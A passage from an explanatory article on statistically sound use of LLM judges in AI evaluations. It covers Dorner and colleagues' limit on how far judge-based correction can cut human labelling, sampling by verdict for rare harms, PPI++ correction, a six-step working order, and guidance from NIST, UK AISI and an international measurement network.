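Arawjo's rule of thumb, based on these results, is that a judge is worth using when its ρ² is about 0.4 or higher. Below 0.2, the evaluator can either analyse the human labels alone or improve the judge and test it again on other labels.

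Even a judge that meets the minimum ρ² of 0.4 may save too little labelling to justify the work. With 30 human labels and 300 judged responses per condition, a judge at that minimum adds the equivalent of only 17 human labels. If setting up and checking the judge takes longer than having people label 17 more responses, labelling them is the better choice.

Both judges in the example pass at a true rate of 10%, with ρ² values of 0.46 and 0.61, but neither passes at 1%, where the prompt changes raise ρ² from 0.10 to 0.18. To reach 0.4 at that rate with a sensitivity of 0.85, the judge would need a specificity of about 0.991. When harm is rare, reducing false alarms therefore helps a randomly labelled sample more than trying to catch the last few harmful responses.

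### The limit on what correction can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no better than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many responses the judge grades.

The graded model's true score is the share of its responses that are, for example, correct or safe. The judge's accuracy is the share of responses on which its verdict is right. If the judge's accuracy is at least 50% and no higher than the model's true score, then ρ² is at most 0.5, and each human label is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.5), or two.

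A safety example shows where the half comes from. Suppose 200 of 2,000 responses are harmful, so the model's score is 90%, and the judge is also right on 90%, making 200 errors. The most useful judge of this kind would catch all 200 harmful responses and raise 200 false alarms. Only half of its flags would be right, which gives a ρ² of 0.44 and makes each human label worth 1.8 labels without the judge. As the harm rate and the judge's error rate fall together, the best possible ρ² approaches 0.5. If some of the judge's errors are missed harmful responses instead of false alarms, the judge is less useful.

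The proof has several conditions:

- People and the judge both give yes-or-no scores. A similar limit holds for PPI++ when the judge gives probabilities.
- People label a random sample of the responses.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the scores, without modelling how they depend on the prompts.

If the judge makes fewer errors than the model has failures, the limit rises in proportion. With half as many errors as failures, each label could be worth up to four. The improved judge makes 84 errors and the model has 200 failures, so the limit is about 4.8, but a label in the example is actually worth only 2.07.

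In experiments with the leading models of 2024, the best possible gain was nearly always below two, and often far below it on MMLU. It was higher when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts also increased the gain, to slightly above two for one model that was about 5% less accurate than the judge. The theorem doesn't depend on which models an evaluator uses, although the models in these experiments are now old.

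The theorem's limit often applies when testing a new frontier model's knowledge or reasoning, because the available judges are often weaker than the model. Such judges can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, so an evaluator who needed 1,000 would still need at least 500. Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible when there is enough data to train a specialised judge, or when grading is much easier than doing the task. For instance, recognising that a reply contains instructions for a crime may be easier than writing them.

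In safety evaluations, though, the limit can apply even to a judge that is far more capable than the graded model. If 1% of responses are harmful, the model's score is 99%, and the limit applies unless the judge is right on more than 99% of responses. The improved judge is right on 96.9%, so the limit applies to it. Combining its verdicts with the 300 human labels gives an estimate about as precise as 355 human labels would give alone.

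The theorem assumes a random sample, so choosing which responses to label can avoid this limit. In the 1% example, the improved judge flags about 76 responses. If people label all of these and a random 224 of the others, the standard error falls to about 0.33 points, compared with 0.38 when they do the same with the original judge. Matching 0.33 points with a purely random sample would take about 930 labels. However, the usual confidence interval is unreliable here, because most random samples of 224 contain none of the three harmful responses that the improved judge missed.

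### When only single verdicts matter

A corrected total doesn't help someone who has to act on each response, such as a developer who filters training data, rewards a model during training or blocks harmful replies before users see them.

As a filter, the improved judge would leave 30 harmful responses in the data and remove 54 harmless ones, while the original judge would leave 40 and remove 90. For these uses, the evaluator should use human labels to tune the judge and then to test its sensitivity and specificity on fresh examples. The evaluator can also adjust the balance between sensitivity and specificity to suit the task. For example, a filter for dangerous training data can tolerate more false alarms than a filter on replies to ordinary users.

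### A working order

For an evaluation that reports a rate, the results so far suggest the following order:

1. *Improve the judge on separate data.* Use pilot responses or a part of the data set aside at random, and try cheap changes first. Stop when further tuning would use labels that the correction needs more.
2. *Freeze the judge.* Record the exact model version, provider, prompt and settings, and keep a log of every verdict.
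3. *Label a random sample of the responses being measured.* People should label them without seeing the verdicts. If harm is rare, label by verdict and keep a large random sample of the responses that passed.
4. *Check ρ² and correct the rate.* Use PPI++ for a random sample, or the weighted estimate for a sample drawn by verdict. If ρ² is below 0.2 in a random sample, report the human labels alone.
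5. *Report the raw and corrected results together.*
6. *Repeat the check when the judge or the graded model changes.*

In the example, a typical report would give a raw rate of 11.2%, a corrected rate of 10.0% with a 95% interval from 7.6% to 12.4%, and a ρ² of 0.61. Arawjo's checklist also includes how people chose and labelled the sample, how well they agreed, which correction the evaluator used, and how many labels the sample was effectively worth. The report should include the raw rate so that readers can see how much the correction changed the result.

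Step 6 is the easiest to skip. A judge can change without its name changing, since providers may alter how they run a model. When the graded model changes, reusing 300 old labels with the improved judge and the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new model. Using PPI++ with 100 new labels on a random sample gives about 1.9 points without that assumption. This is slightly less precise, but it avoids the mistake that put the better model far behind in Fiedler's comparison.

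### What official guidance asks

The most specific official guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United Kingdom and the United States. The network asks evaluators to validate the judge against human judgments on a representative sample, check it for bias and calibration, report uncertainty, and keep the judge's logs, model version and settings. It lists using several judges, using several rubrics, and prediction-powered inference as options. It doesn't set a minimum number of labels or a minimum accuracy for the judge.

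The network also asks evaluators to use the same rubrics and graders for every model so that results are comparable, although Fiedler's comparison shows that this isn't enough.

The guidance mainly covers capability tests. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave, which include many of the safety evaluations where judges have failed. Its advice on judges could apply there too, but the guidance doesn't address rare harms or attacks that benefit from a judge's false alarms.

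The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for confidence intervals and for "error mitigation" when a language model is the judge, but such calls often don't recommend methods.

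*LLM judges on trial*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), introduces a regression framework by Dubois and colleagues. The framework uses one analysis both to answer the evaluator's main question and to estimate how the judge differs from human graders. The evaluator therefore doesn't need a separate study of the judge, but still needs human grades to compare with the judge's.

None of this settles how to divide a small budget. The international network acknowledges that outside evaluators may not be able to afford everything it recommends, and leaves open which practices they should prioritize.
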